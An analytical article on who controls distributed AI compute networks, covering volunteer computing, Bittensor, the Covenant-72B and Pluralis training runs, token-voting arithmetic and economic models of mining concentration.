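# Governance of distributed compute infrastructure and the concentration of control

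## What owning and controlling a compute network mean

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, together with the hardware that supplies it. Most of that hardware is graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Training a leading language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months, and normally one company gathers them in one building or a few. A distributed compute network instead uses the internet to pool the work of machines in many places, belonging to many owners. Scientists have used such networks since the 1990s, for instance to search radio signals for signs of life, and several start-ups have used them to train language models since about 2024.

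Interest in pooled compute networks, especially among the people who build them, comes largely from how few companies own conventional hardware. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Liberman and Liberman (2026) argue in *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI* that whoever controls the infrastructure decides what others may build on it, and that an open pool would make the big cloud companies optional without having to beat them. The two brothers founded such a network, Gonka, so their article argues for dispersal but does not test it. A writer in Observer who also works on distributed training is more guarded and concedes that distributed infrastructure and open access "are separate things".

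When many people own a network's machines, the central question is whether control stays spread among them or still ends up with a few people. Control here means the power to decide what the network does, who may take part, whom it pays and how its rules change.

People who worry about dangerous AI have their own reason to ask whether a network has a hidden centre. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that a network with no centre might leave governments no obvious place to stop a harmful model or hold somebody responsible for it. They take no position on whether decentralising AI is good. Finding a hidden centre might reassure a regulator, though it would disappoint the Libermans.

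### Location, ownership and control

People call a network "decentralised" because its machines are in many places, because the machines belong to many owners, or because many participants share in the decisions. None of these guarantees the others.

In the ordinary AI industry, the owner and the user of a chip can be different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The cloud company owns the chips, while the laboratory chooses which model to train on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company but cautions that a data-centre developer or outside investors may own part of it.

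Ownership and control are also split when a home computer works for a science project. The volunteer owns the machine, and a distant research group decides what it calculates. David Anderson, who led the development of the main software for such projects, estimated in *BOINC* (2019) that a typical project spends about $100,000 a year on servers and staff. Three of the large projects averaged about one petaFLOPS each (a million billion calculations per second), and renting that much computing power from Amazon would have cost about $42 million a year. Volunteers bought almost all the hardware and paid for the electricity.

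Ownership does let a volunteer limit how hard the machine works, or disconnect it. How much leverage this gives the volunteer depends on how easily the network can replace the machine, and designers work hard to make replacement easy. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model training run that kept slightly more participants active than it needed in each round, so that another quickly took the place of any that dropped out. This is sensible engineering, but it also means that one owner who leaves in protest has little effect on the run.

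### A grid of training regimes

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many locations the chips are in and how many parties contribute them.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One contributing party | Centralised: xAI's Grok 3 | Multi-site: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| Many contributing parties | Hypothetical, no example given | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

In the source, the top right-hand cell is labelled "distributed training". "Multi-site training" is a less confusing term, because every large run is now spread over many GPUs, even when it takes place in one building.

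The same technical advance made both cells on the right possible. In a common method of training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the data, and then all the groups average their changes. Traditionally they do this after every batch of data. Suppose a batch takes 4 seconds and the exchange takes 60 seconds over the public internet. The chips then work for only 4 of every 64 seconds, or 6.25% of the time. Newer methods let each group work alone for as many as 500 batches between exchanges. The chips then work for 2,000 seconds and wait for 60, so they are working about 97% of the time. This gain doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so a company with ten data centres benefits just as a crowd of strangers does. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to adopt any innovation from decentralised training that gives them an advantage.

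The grid has no axis for control. Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as training without a central coordinating entity, but a run's place in the grid depends only on the two counts. INTELLECT-1, for example, used compute from 30 independent providers across three continents (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*), which puts it in the bottom right-hand cell. Yet all the machines joined one private network, and Lidin and colleagues class the run as "permissioned", meaning that its participants came from an approved list.

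When Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, no training protocol had become fully decentralised, and they knew that the cell was partly an aspiration. They distinguish algorithmic centralisation, in which all copies of the model synchronise through a single server, from operational centralisation, in which an organisation coordinates what each GPU does, monitors the machines and manages the resources. A network free of both would need machines that start and coordinate tasks among themselves, let newcomers in without anyone's approval, and verify one another's work by cryptographic proof. A year later, that was still a goal for at least one prominent project. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report an open run with 330 contributing machines, which they say was not decentralised because it depended on machines belonging to their own company, Pluralis.

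### Four kinds of network

In volunteer computing, members of the public lend their own devices to research. Anderson counted about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices at the end of 2018. Most projects ran on BOINC, the software that his team at Berkeley wrote. Owners choose which projects to support and how to divide their computers' time among them, but they have very little choice within a project. Each project is independent and has its own server, which hands out the jobs, checks the results and awards credit points.

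Some compute networks pay the people who run their hardware instead of relying on goodwill. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes operators who install and maintain hardware in return for digital tokens, often within a DAO, an organisation whose members make decisions through software on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep in step). The paper also holds that such a system is decentralised only if its governance is. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) identifies four roles in Bittensor, a network of this type. A subnet creator writes the rules for a task and collects a fixed share of the new tokens. Miners do the work, validators score it, and delegators lend tokens to validators they trust in return for a share of the earnings. The software then combines the scores and gives more weight to validators with more stake (tokens locked in the network), so the design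 gives more influence to those backed by more money.

Federations of institutions are the least anonymous of the pooled networks. Universities, laboratories or public agencies each keep their own machines and agree to run one another's jobs, as research grids do. The members know each other and can sign contracts, whereas a volunteer project relies on computers that Anderson calls anonymous and untrusted. Each member also has its own budget and answers to its own users, which gives it some influence when the members negotiate rules. A federation can still leave daily decisions to a shared office or to the member with the biggest machine.

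When one company owns many sites, its network is distributed only geographically, because one management still assigns the work, sets the rules and keeps the model. Companies usually spread training across sites to get enough electricity. The largest training runs were drawing well over 100 megawatts by 2025, as much as about 80,000 households use, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few single locations can supply that much, so companies link several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Unused fibre-optic cable could let them link sites that are farther apart.

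### The control points, from the hardware up

A control point is a function through which one party can stop, steer or exclude others. Eight of them recur across these networks.

1. Chips. The companies that design and sell processors choose who gets them, how many and at what price, and a government can forbid the sale. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to keep their force, because the newer training methods change how people can combine chips without reducing the number they need.

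2. Hosting. Whoever runs the building, the power supply or the network connection can switch machines off, raise the rent or turn a customer away. Storage belongs here too. Participants in Covenant-72B supplied their machines separately, but they exchanged their updates to the model through one company's storage service, Cloudflare R2.

3. Admission. A gatekeeper can refuse a machine, keep it waiting or throw it out. In a permissionless network anyone who meets the technical requirements may join without an organiser's approval, but the requirements themselves can exclude nearly everybody. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips. Agora was open to consumer GPUs, yet a single program under the operator's management, the Authorizer, let each machine in and set the pace at which newcomers entered.

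4. Task assignment. The party that hands out the work decides what the pooled machines are for. It can also starve a participant of jobs, which matters a good deal once jobs bring income. BOINC gives volunteers a partial defence: they can mark a field of science as unwanted, and a project that labels its jobs by field will not send them that work.

5. Checking of work. Somebody has to catch faulty and dishonest machines, and whoever does so can also reject honest work. The basic BOINC method sends each job to two unrelated computers, accepts the result if they agree and tries a third if they don't. The project can write its own test of what counts as agreement. Covenant-72B relied on a validator, a participant who checks what others submit. For a sample of participants in each round, it measured how far their updates reduced the model's errors on a small batch of data. It combined this with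 quicker checks on everyone, then selected the updates that would go into the model. Whoever runs a validator like that influences what the model learns as well as who takes part.

6. Payment. The holder can make taking part unprofitable without ever formally excluding anyone. In Bittensor a validator earns more when its scores lie close to the stake-weighted majority, so the largest stakeholders have a strong hand in setting the standard that other validators find it profitable to follow. Volunteers who earn only credit points have much less to lose.

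7. Software upgrades. Whoever can change the program on every machine can rewrite the rules for admission, tasks, checking and payment. The astronomers behind *SETI@home* (2025) recall that volunteers once had to install a new version whenever the analysis changed. After the project moved to BOINC in 2005, updates went through without the user doing anything. This was more convenient for everyone, and it removed the moment at which an owner could decline. BOINC projects sign their programs with a private key, preferably on a computer that never touches a network. The precaution keeps intruders out and leaves upgrades to whoever has that computer. Where a project publishes its source code, volunteers can build and run their own version instead.

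8. The finished model. Training produces a set of numbers, the weights, and a party that holds all of them can sell access, restrict it or withhold the model altogether. Lidin and colleagues gave up that power over Covenant-72B when they published its weights under an Apache licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse them. Avraham and colleagues want something different. In their design each contributor's machine holds only one slice of the model, so that nobody can walk off with the whole and its value stays inside the network. Somebody then has to decide who may use the model and on what terms, which gives whoever runs the network a lasting importance that the publisher of an open model does not have.

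Different parties can hold different points of control, and some are harder to escape than others. A network with ten thousand owners may depend on one signing key. If the network's software is open, dissatisfied owners can fork it by copying the software or the records and continuing under different rules. A fork can end a party's control over upgrades or payment if enough machines follow, but it does not help an owner whose supplier will not sell or whose landlord has cut the power.

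## Theory: can many owners leave control with a few?

People who own a network's machines can withdraw them, and people who dislike its rules can copy the software and start again. If those threats are credible, whoever runs the network has to keep its members reasonably content, even if they have no vote. Dispersing the machines among many owners also makes the network hard to capture from outside, since no single raid or purchase can take all of them. This theoretical case for dispersal draws on two older arguments.

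The legal scholar Yochai Benkler asked in *Coase's Penguin* (2002) and *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) how thousands of people could write Linux or Wikipedia without a boss. He argued first that once ordinary people owned the computers the work needed, they could start a project without asking an investor or an employer. He called such work peer production, and thought it suited jobs that divide into small, independent pieces that are easy to put back together. In *Sharing Nicely* (2004) he added that a home computer sits idle for much of the day, so its owner gives up very little by lending it.

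This describes SETI@home well, because each volunteer's computer can analyze its piece of radio signal independently. It fits language model training less well, because some person or program has to keep combining the machines' work and decide which contributions to accept. Benkler allowed that combining the pieces might need a little hierarchy, but in model training that hierarchy controls a great deal.

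The other argument comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and managers have more reason to listen to people who could leave. But Hirschman also saw that exit can protect bad managers, as it did at Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, the government covered the losses, and the railway's managers no longer heard from the people who would have complained loudest. Exit could protect bad managers of a compute network in the same way if its most demanding members leave quietly and newcomers or investors make up the loss.

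### When leaving and forking are credible threats

An owner's threat to leave is credible if the owner would lose little by leaving and the people in charge would lose a lot. An owner can move a general-purpose GPU to another network or rent it out, but a chip built only to mine Bitcoin is nearly worthless for anything else. Leaving is more expensive if the rules lock up the owner's stake for months. Tokens the owner has already earned also raise the cost, because their price may fall if many people leave at once.

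Spare machines, like those in the Covenant-72B run, mean that departures hurt the people in charge less. If a network needs 1,000 similar machines and has 50 in reserve, the amount of work done doesn't fall until the fifty-first machine leaves. Small owners therefore have to leave at about the same time to have any effect, which takes organisation. Someone who owns 200 of the machines can slow the work without anyone else leaving, so being able to leave gives the most bargaining power to the owners with the most hardware.

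Forking is harder than leaving because the dissenters need a working network afterwards. They can copy open-source code in minutes, but whether they can copy the model depends on the network's design. Anyone can continue from Covenant-72B's published weights. Under Avraham and colleagues' sliced design, the feature that prevents theft of the model also prevents dissenters from taking it unless they persuade the holders of every slice to join them.

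Users and a brand are even harder to take along. Customers have connected their own software to the original network and know its name, which its founders may have trademarked. Walch (2019), in *Deconstructing "Decentralization"*, points out that a fork of ordinary open-source software may hardly affect anyone else, but a fork of a blockchain creates a new token whose value depends on how many people follow. Everyone therefore has to guess which side the others will choose, which favors the side with the founders and the familiar name. Some blockchain communities have still split, so the threat to fork can be credible.

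The claim about seizure is better supported. Walch cites BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that kept running despite threats to shut it down and widespread copyright infringement by its users. Spreading out the machines helps protect a network from outsiders, but it does not restrain insiders who hold the upgrade key or run the scoring server. A court or thief who obtains that key also gains control of much of the network without touching any contributor's machine.

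### Shareholders and managers

Large companies had many scattered owners long before computer networks did. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking. They judged that managers controlled 44% of these companies, because no shareholder owned enough shares to choose the directors. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, owned about a third of 1% of the company.

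Managers kept control through the annual vote. Few shareholders attended the meeting, so the company sent them a form that gave their votes to a committee chosen by management. The same directors usually stayed whether or not a shareholder signed it. Dispersed ownership made managers more secure, because anyone who wanted to replace them had to pay to reach thousands of other shareholders and would then share any benefit with all of them.

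In a well-known reply, the law professor Henry Manne argued in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965) that bad management lowers the share price until an outsider finds it worthwhile to buy a majority and replace the managers. Token holders could hope for the same kind of takeover if their tokens carry binding votes. But a takeover would not remove control from a founder who personally holds the signing key, and it would replace dispersed ownership with a majority owner.

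### One large holder and a thousand small ones

Suppose one holder has 10% of a network's votes and 1,000 others have 0.09% each. The small holders together hold 90%, so they appear to be in control.

Low turnout can let the large holder decide the outcome. If only a tenth of the small holders vote, they cast 9%, and the large holder's 10% beats them even if they all vote against it. If a fifth of them vote, they cast 18%, and the large holder loses only if more than 14 of those 18 points go against it.

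A large holder can keep control even at full turnout. If every small holder votes, and each is as likely to vote yes as no independently of the rest, their votes mostly cancel out. The net result, yes minus no, has a standard deviation of 0.09 × √1,000, or about 2.85 percentage points. The large holder decides the outcome whenever that net result is smaller than 10 points in either direction. Since 10 points is about 3.5 standard deviations, this happens about 99.95% of the time. By the same method, any one small holder decides roughly one vote in 19,000. The large holder therefore has about 19,000 times a small holder's chance of deciding the outcome, with only 111 times as many votes.

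People don't vote at random, though, and if the small holders share an interest, their votes stop cancelling out. With full turnout, 556 of them voting together can outvote the large holder and the other 444 combined. Even if only 112 small holders, with 10.08% of the vote, always vote together and everyone else still votes at random, the large holder's chance of being decisive falls to just under half.

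Somebody has to organise that group, and its members have to trust the organiser. Some networks make this easier by letting holders delegate their votes. A popular delegate may then collect more votes than the large holder had. The small holders would have replaced one powerful party with another, although they can take their votes back from a delegate. A minimum turnout would prevent a decision based on only 19% of the votes. It would also prevent dissatisfied holders from changing anything when few people vote, which benefits whoever already runs the network.

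### Groups without formal rules

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), Jo Freeman argued that trying to avoid these problems by having no offices or formal votes makes them worse. She had been active in the American women's liberation movement, where many groups rejected leaders on principle. She held that any group that stays together for long develops a structure, whether its members want one or not. Without official rules, that structure is often a circle of friends who talk between meetings and listen to one another more than to anyone else. The group never elected these friends, so it can't vote them out, and newcomers may not know how the group makes decisions.

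In a compute network, the circle might be a few engineers who wrote the training code and share a private chat, whether or not they own any machines. Other contributors could object to a change on a public forum, but by then the engineers might have tested it and scheduled its release. Contributors who can't follow the code would have to rely on the engineers' account of it.

In *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), Cathy Levine called Freeman's article destructive and defended small leaderless groups as a deliberate strategy. Both wrote as participants and neither compared a sample of groups, so their essays can't establish how often an informal elite forms. Freeman's mechanism seems especially likely in technical work, where few people know enough to check the experts' work.

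Formal participation can also leave control with a few people. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an opinion essay about proposals for community-run AI, observes that the people who attend consultation sessions are mostly activists, academics and professional participants, who don't represent everyone affected. The essay also repeats Marx's argument against the anarchist Proudhon that changing who owns production does not decentralise it if the process itself needs a centre. How much of a centre model training needs depends partly on the technology, which is changing so that machines can now work alone for long stretches between exchanges. Someone still has to set common standards and pay for the shared services.

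### Why the cheapest operator grows

Even if a network began with equal owners and fair rules, competition could make the owners unequal. Economists and computer scientists have worked this out most fully for Bitcoin, where miners race to solve a puzzle by guessing. The winner adds the next batch of payments to the shared record and receives new coins. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to their share of the total computing power. Anyone with more than half of that power can block payments or rewrite earlier entries, so a large share of the hardware brings control as well as income. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes however many machines join, which means that adding machines does not increase the total reward.

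Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, turned this race into a simple model. Each miner buys computing power at a constant cost per unit, and the miners then split a fixed prize in proportion to what they bought. An extra unit is worth less to a large miner than to a small one, because it also reduces the reward on the units the miner already owns. If the prize is 1, the total computing power is Q and a miner's share is x, then an extra unit brings in (1 − x)/Q. The miner keeps buying until this falls to the unit cost, c, which gives:

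x = 1 − cQ

All miners face the same Q, so a miner with a lower cost c has a larger share, and a miner whose cQ is 1 or more buys nothing.

Miners with equal costs end up the same size, but small differences in cost have large effects. If 100 miners have equal costs and one more has costs 20% lower, the formula gives the lower-cost miner 20.6% of all the computing power and each of the others about 0.8%. With five of these lower-cost miners, the other 100 drop out. Arnosti and Weinberg prove that whenever one miner's costs are 20% below another's and both keep mining, the lower-cost miner must have at least 20% of the total.

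They then add economies of scale, such as bulk discounts and cheaper cooling. If doubling an investment multiplies a miner's weight in the race by 2.14 instead of 2, at most 11 miners can stay in business, even if they all face the same prices. An established miner may also keep out a more efficient newcomer.

How well this applies to pooled AI compute depends on the assumptions, especially the fixed prize. A network that divides a preset number of new tokens among its contributors each day is in much the same position as Bitcoin. If it sells computing to customers instead, an extra machine may bring in extra revenue, and owners with higher costs can stay in business as long as customers will pay their price. But a large operator's new machines no longer reduce its earnings from the old ones. That reduction was the model's only limit on growth, so without it an operator with low costs has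 an incentive to keep expanding for as long as it can.

The assumption of constant unit cost is doubtful for small owners. Someone with an idle gaming computer has already paid for it and can lend it for the price of the electricity, up to that machine's capacity. They will stay in as long as the reward covers the electricity, which is much easier than covering the full cost of new equipment. Benkler's point about idle computers therefore counts against the oligopoly, but it applies much less to contributors who have to buy eight data-centre GPUs before they can take part.

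Arnosti and Weinberg also treat the purchase of equipment as a single decision, although real miners continually buy and retire machines. They argue that accounting for this wouldn't change the basic incentive. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019) supports them with a later model that follows miners' wealth over time, in which cheaper energy or better equipment still helps a miner become dominant. Arnosti and Weinberg leave open whether concentration might drive away Bitcoin's users and reduce the value of mining rewards. They suggest that future currencies could select participants by the coins they hold, since coin prices vary much less from place to place than electricity prices. This would reduce the cost advantage, but it would tie influence directly to wealth.

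### Equal power and free identities

A network's designers might try to correct these inequalities by paying small participants proportionally more. In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether any system of rewards could do this. They measure "effective power", which belongs to whoever runs the computers that help to maintain the record. Many Bitcoin miners join a pool, whose operator combines their computing power. These miners own their hardware, but the operator has all the effective power. Berle and Means described a similar separation of ownership from control in large corporations.

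Kwon and colleagues call a network fully decentralised if it has a large number of participants with equal effective power. They show that a network will get there if its rewards meet four conditions:

- Enough participants make a profit.
- Handing your resources to someone else pays no better than taking part yourself.
- Pretending to be several participants pays no better than being one.
- The gap between large and small participants closes over time.

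All four conditions are very hard to meet together when creating extra identities costs nothing. Suppose a network pays according to the square root of each participant's computing power. Someone with 100 units then earns only 10 times as much as someone with one unit. By registering as 100 people with one unit each, the larger participant can raise that to 100 times as much. The network could discourage this by paying less when there are more participants, but then people gain by merging under one operator.

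Kwon and colleagues prove that when an extra identity costs nothing, only strictly proportional pay removes both the incentive to split into several identities and the incentive to merge. Under proportional pay, large and small participants grow at the same average rate, so only luck can close the gap between them. In one of their calculations, the richest participant starts with 10,000 times the resources of a poorer one, and the chance that the two ever become equal is less than 1 in 100,000.

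Identity checks would change the result, because a network that can identify its participants can charge extra for a second identity. But whoever does the checking becomes a gatekeeper, and Kwon and colleagues see a contradiction between spreading power evenly and trusting nobody to check identities. Universities in a federation have already accepted that they must know one another, so the problem hardly arises there.

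Technical solutions look weaker. Some designers have proposed puzzles that let a pool's members steal the reward, so that no operator would risk handing out work. But many people already accept a similar risk when they pay cloud-mining companies to mine for them, since the company could keep the rewards without leaving clear evidence. Another idea is to base power on reputation, which nobody can lend or split, but participants would again need to know who the others are.

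The proof also assumes that people take part to profit from the network itself. Kwon and colleagues mention companies that help run a currency because their own business depends on it, but this brought in participants without making them equal. Kwon and colleagues also found that blockchains with no rewards attracted very few participants. BOINC's volunteers donate computing power, but they have so little say within a project that their example doesn't show that unpaid participants would share control evenly.

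Equality is also a demanding standard. If ten participants each held 9% of the power and 1,000 more shared the remaining 10%, power would be far from equal, yet no single participant could dictate to the rest. The theorem shows that equal power is very unlikely in an open network, but it does not prove that a few people must be in charge. A network could also separate votes from hardware and give each person one vote, but that would again require an identity check to establish who is a separate person.

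### How the word "decentralised" can hide power

Walch, a law professor, finds that people use "decentralised" to mean either that many computers hold the record, so it will survive if some of them fail, or that nobody has concentrated power. Speakers switch between the two meanings and offer the number of computers as proof that power is widely shared. She compares this to a man who looks for his lost glasses under a streetlight because that is where he can see. It is much easier to count machines than to find out who can persuade their owners to install an update.

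Schneider (2019) takes a similar view in *Decentralization*, calling the word a "rhetorical strategy" that draws attention to some parts of a proposed social order and away from others. A world map of contributors' computers can have this effect because it doesn't show who holds the signing key. Walch's rule of thumb for regulators is that a system is not decentralised if some people have to keep secrets from the others. Secrecy reveals an inner circle even when there is a good reason for it, such as fixing a security flaw before anyone exploits it.

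Walch is most concerned about accountability. If nobody seems to be in charge, nobody has to answer for what happens, a protection she calls the "Veil of Decentralization". Company directors owe legal duties to the people whose money they manage. Walch had urged similar duties for the main developers of a blockchain, but nobody had imposed them when she wrote. The developers can reply that they cannot force anyone to run their software, which Walch accepts. But that reply is weak if owners cannot easily refuse, either because updates install themselves or because refusing means losing the income that paid for the machine.

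## Experiments: who made the decisions in internet-wide training runs

Whether a machine's owner can refuse an organiser's choices depends on the network. The run to examine most closely is Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026 as the largest training run yet to pool machines over the internet. Most of them work for Covenant AI, the start-up that organised the run, so they are describing their own project. The model has 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. These tokens are words or parts of words, unrelated to the tokens that blockchains pay out.

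### One round of Covenant-72B

The run took place on Bittensor, in rounds of about 21 minutes. Participants, which Lidin and colleagues call peers, all began each round with identical copies of the model.

The peer first trained its copy of the model for 30 steps. Covenant AI had set the number of steps, the amount of text in each (192 passages of 2,048 tokens) and a 20-minute time limit. It had also prepared the text, assigned each peer a portion and put it all in online storage for them to download. The peer's owner controlled little besides the hardware.

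The peer then compressed its update, the list of changes that training had made to the parameters. It used the compression method from SparseLoCo, the training algorithm that Covenant AI chose. This method divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each block. Each number kept takes 14 bits to send, 2 for a rough value and 12 for its position. A block therefore shrinks from 131,072 bits (4,096 numbers of 32 bits each) to 896, a factor of 146. The peer adds most of what it left out to its next update, so small changes eventually get through.

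Next, the peer uploaded the compressed update to its own storage space at Cloudflare, an internet company, where all the other participants could read it. The peers therefore did not need to connect directly to one another, but they could not share updates unless Cloudflare's service was working.

The whole exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the peers were computing for 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say that downloads ran at no more than 500 megabits per second, a speed many homes have. But a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 20 of them at that speed would take more than ten minutes, far longer than the reported 70 seconds. The limit may apply to each GPU instead of each peer, in which case a home connection would not have been enough.

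As the updates arrived, a validator chose up to 20 of them to count. It used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues first tried on a model with 1.2 billion parameters in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). The validator measures how much a peer's update reduces the model's errors on a random sample of text and on the text assigned to that peer. An honest peer's update should help more with the assigned text, but an update copied from somebody else should not.

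These tests are slow, so validators in the 2025 run could compare only five peers per round. They therefore kept a running rating for each peer, as chess federations do for players. They also ran quicker checks on more peers, such as whether the update had arrived on time. Each failure cut one part of the peer's score by a quarter of its current value, so five failures would remove about three-quarters of that part.

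Finally, every peer downloaded the chosen updates, averaged them and applied the result to its own copy. Each chosen update had equal weight, and the software scaled down unusually large ones so that no single peer could dominate. A peer could in principle have averaged a different set, but its copy would then have drifted away from the validator's, its updates would have scored badly and its income would have fallen. The designers intended this. Lidin and colleagues write in the Gauntlet paper that it allows the system to "easily propagate various control mechanisms".

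### Decisions outside the rounds

Covenant AI also chose the model's architecture and training text, and it changed the plan several times during training. Too few peers took part to get through the text on schedule, so around step 80,000 the team stopped lowering the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) for 13,500 steps. When progress stalled at about 110,000 steps, it reduced the effect of each round's average by 35%. For the last 14 billion tokens, it switched from ordinary web text to a mixture that included instructions, computer code and mathematics. The team then turned the finished model into a chatbot without the network.

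Lidin and colleagues mention no vote on any of this. The peers influenced the first change only because there were too few of them. Most contributors probably wouldn't want to vote on a learning rate, a technical matter that any training team has to settle quickly. They have more reason to want a say in the choice of text, which affects which languages and subjects the model handles well. In this run, the final switch of text raised the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, from 62.5% to 67.1%.

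### Who took part, and who ran the validator

The Covenant-72B training run was open to anyone with eight B200 GPUs. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and the run used updates from 16.9 of them. At eight GPUs per peer, that is about 135 GPUs, or somewhat more because some peers had larger machines.

At least 70 different peer identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one owner can also register several identities, so there could be fewer than 70 separate owners.

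Gauntlet's designers knew that one operator could use multiple identities, and they used payment to discourage it. In the 2025 version, a peer's pay depends on the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score in the round, so a peer with twice the difference earns four times as much. Someone with ten GPUs therefore does better to enter one strong peer than ten weak ones. The disadvantage, which Kwon and colleagues' theorem predicts, is that paying more than proportionally gives small owners a reason to merge under one operator. The designers accepted this, saying they preferred fewer good peers with a lot of computing power behind each.

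The validator had more influence than any peer. Bittensor can combine the scores of several validators, but in the 2025 run the one with the most stake supplied both the list of 15 peers whose updates counted and the official copies of the model that newcomers started from. Lidin and colleagues called this a simplification that later versions could decentralise. In their account of Covenant-72B a year later, they refer only to "a validator", without naming its operator or explaining whether anyone else could overrule it.

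### Runs with an approved list

Other organisers chose their participants in advance. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect organised in 2024, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using at most 14 machines at a time, each with eight GPUs. Nous Research's Psyche Consilience is larger, with 40 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens in its first run. Lidin and colleagues class both as closed to anyone without approval and present their own open run as the more democratic alternative.

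Admission was more open in Covenant-72B, but a contributor approved by Prime Intellect knew which company to complain to, whereas a peer rejected by Gauntlet had been scored by a validator whose operator the published account does not name. In both cases a start-up wrote the rules, and start-ups have to satisfy their investors. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in this field by 2025, including $50 million for Nous Research and $20 million for Prime Intellect.

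Others had let strangers train language models for pay before Covenant AI's team did. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, report that open participants on another part of Bittensor were training models of up to 14 billion parameters in August 2024. Each participant trained a whole model alone, so they had no shared model to govern. Whoever trained the best model took the entire reward, which gave participants a reason to hoard their models.

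### Pluralis and the consumer GPU

Pluralis opened its run to much cheaper machines. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, it trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Contributors needed 80 gigabytes of system memory, a GPU with 24 gigabytes of its own memory, and a fast, responsive internet connection. Of the 330 contributed machines, 55% used one of two Nvidia gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or 5090. Pluralis excluded most data-centre chips, partly to show that its system did not need them.

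Pluralis admitted about 60 contributors at a time, and 404 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join never got in. Those that did typically waited about six hours. A limit was technically necessary, because more copies of the model are harder to keep in agreement. But Avraham and colleagues describe how the operator could change the limit and the hardware requirements during the run. It could also expel a machine by declining to renew its short-lived access credential. Contributors had to run unmodified software, whereas Gauntlet lets peers alter their own training code.

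Pluralis's machines held the most important positions. The system cuts the model into seven slices, and all the text passes through them in order. The company alone ran the first and last slices, on 24 machines, and kept another four machines in each of the five slices between them. If it had switched off the 24, training would have stopped, and the contributors could not have carried on because none of them held either end of the model. Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages that kept the copies in agreement, because if the machine doing this job left halfway through, part of the model would go without averaging for everyone.

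Pluralis probably supplied most of the computing power as well. During one stable stretch of the run, the first and last slices accounted for 30% of the network's rated computing power. If Pluralis's 20 machines in the middle slices had the same average rating as its 24 in the first and last slices, its total share was about 56%.

Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This may well have been true of every contributor, but it is hard to apply to Pluralis, which could have assembled the whole model because it had machines in all seven slices and regularly saved copies to cloud storage.

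The run also recovered from the sudden loss of many contributors. Around step 40,000 a large group disappeared at once, perhaps because a GPU rental company had an outage. The model's error rose briefly, then recovered within a few thousand steps, or perhaps two days, without anyone intervening. This was an engineering success, but it would discourage contributors who hoped to bargain by threatening to leave, especially since other people kept asking to join throughout the run. Nobody tried a walkout in which contributors also persuaded the people in the queue to stay away, which might have gone differently.

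### A model that contributors cannot take away

Giving each contributor only one slice of the model is part of a plan to pay for larger runs. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) argue that volunteers won't cover training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars unless they can earn the money back. A contributor who could copy the finished model could sell access to it independently, and the others would earn little. They therefore argue that the model should exist only inside the network, which would charge for its use and share the income.

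Slicing alone does not guarantee this, because someone could leave and rejoin under different names until they had collected every slice. Long and colleagues, who also work at Pluralis, prevent it by repeatedly changing neighbouring slices in ways that cancel out.

Suppose one slice multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 15. The network can double the first number and halve the second, giving 6 and 2.5, without changing the product. Later it might multiply the first by 4 and divide the second by 4, giving 24 and 0.625. A thief who took the first slice after the first change and the second slice after the later one would get 6 × 0.625, or 3.75 instead of 15, which is useless. The real method uses large random matrices in the same way, and the machines discard each matrix after use.

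Long and colleagues also estimate how much protection this gives. Suppose a model is split into seven slices, and an attacker has so few machines that its chance of getting a place in any particular slice is 1% at each step. Without the changes, the attacker could expect to collect the whole model after roughly 100 steps. With the changes, it has to obtain all the slices at almost the same moment, and the formula gives it about a two-in-a-billion chance of doing so within 100 steps.

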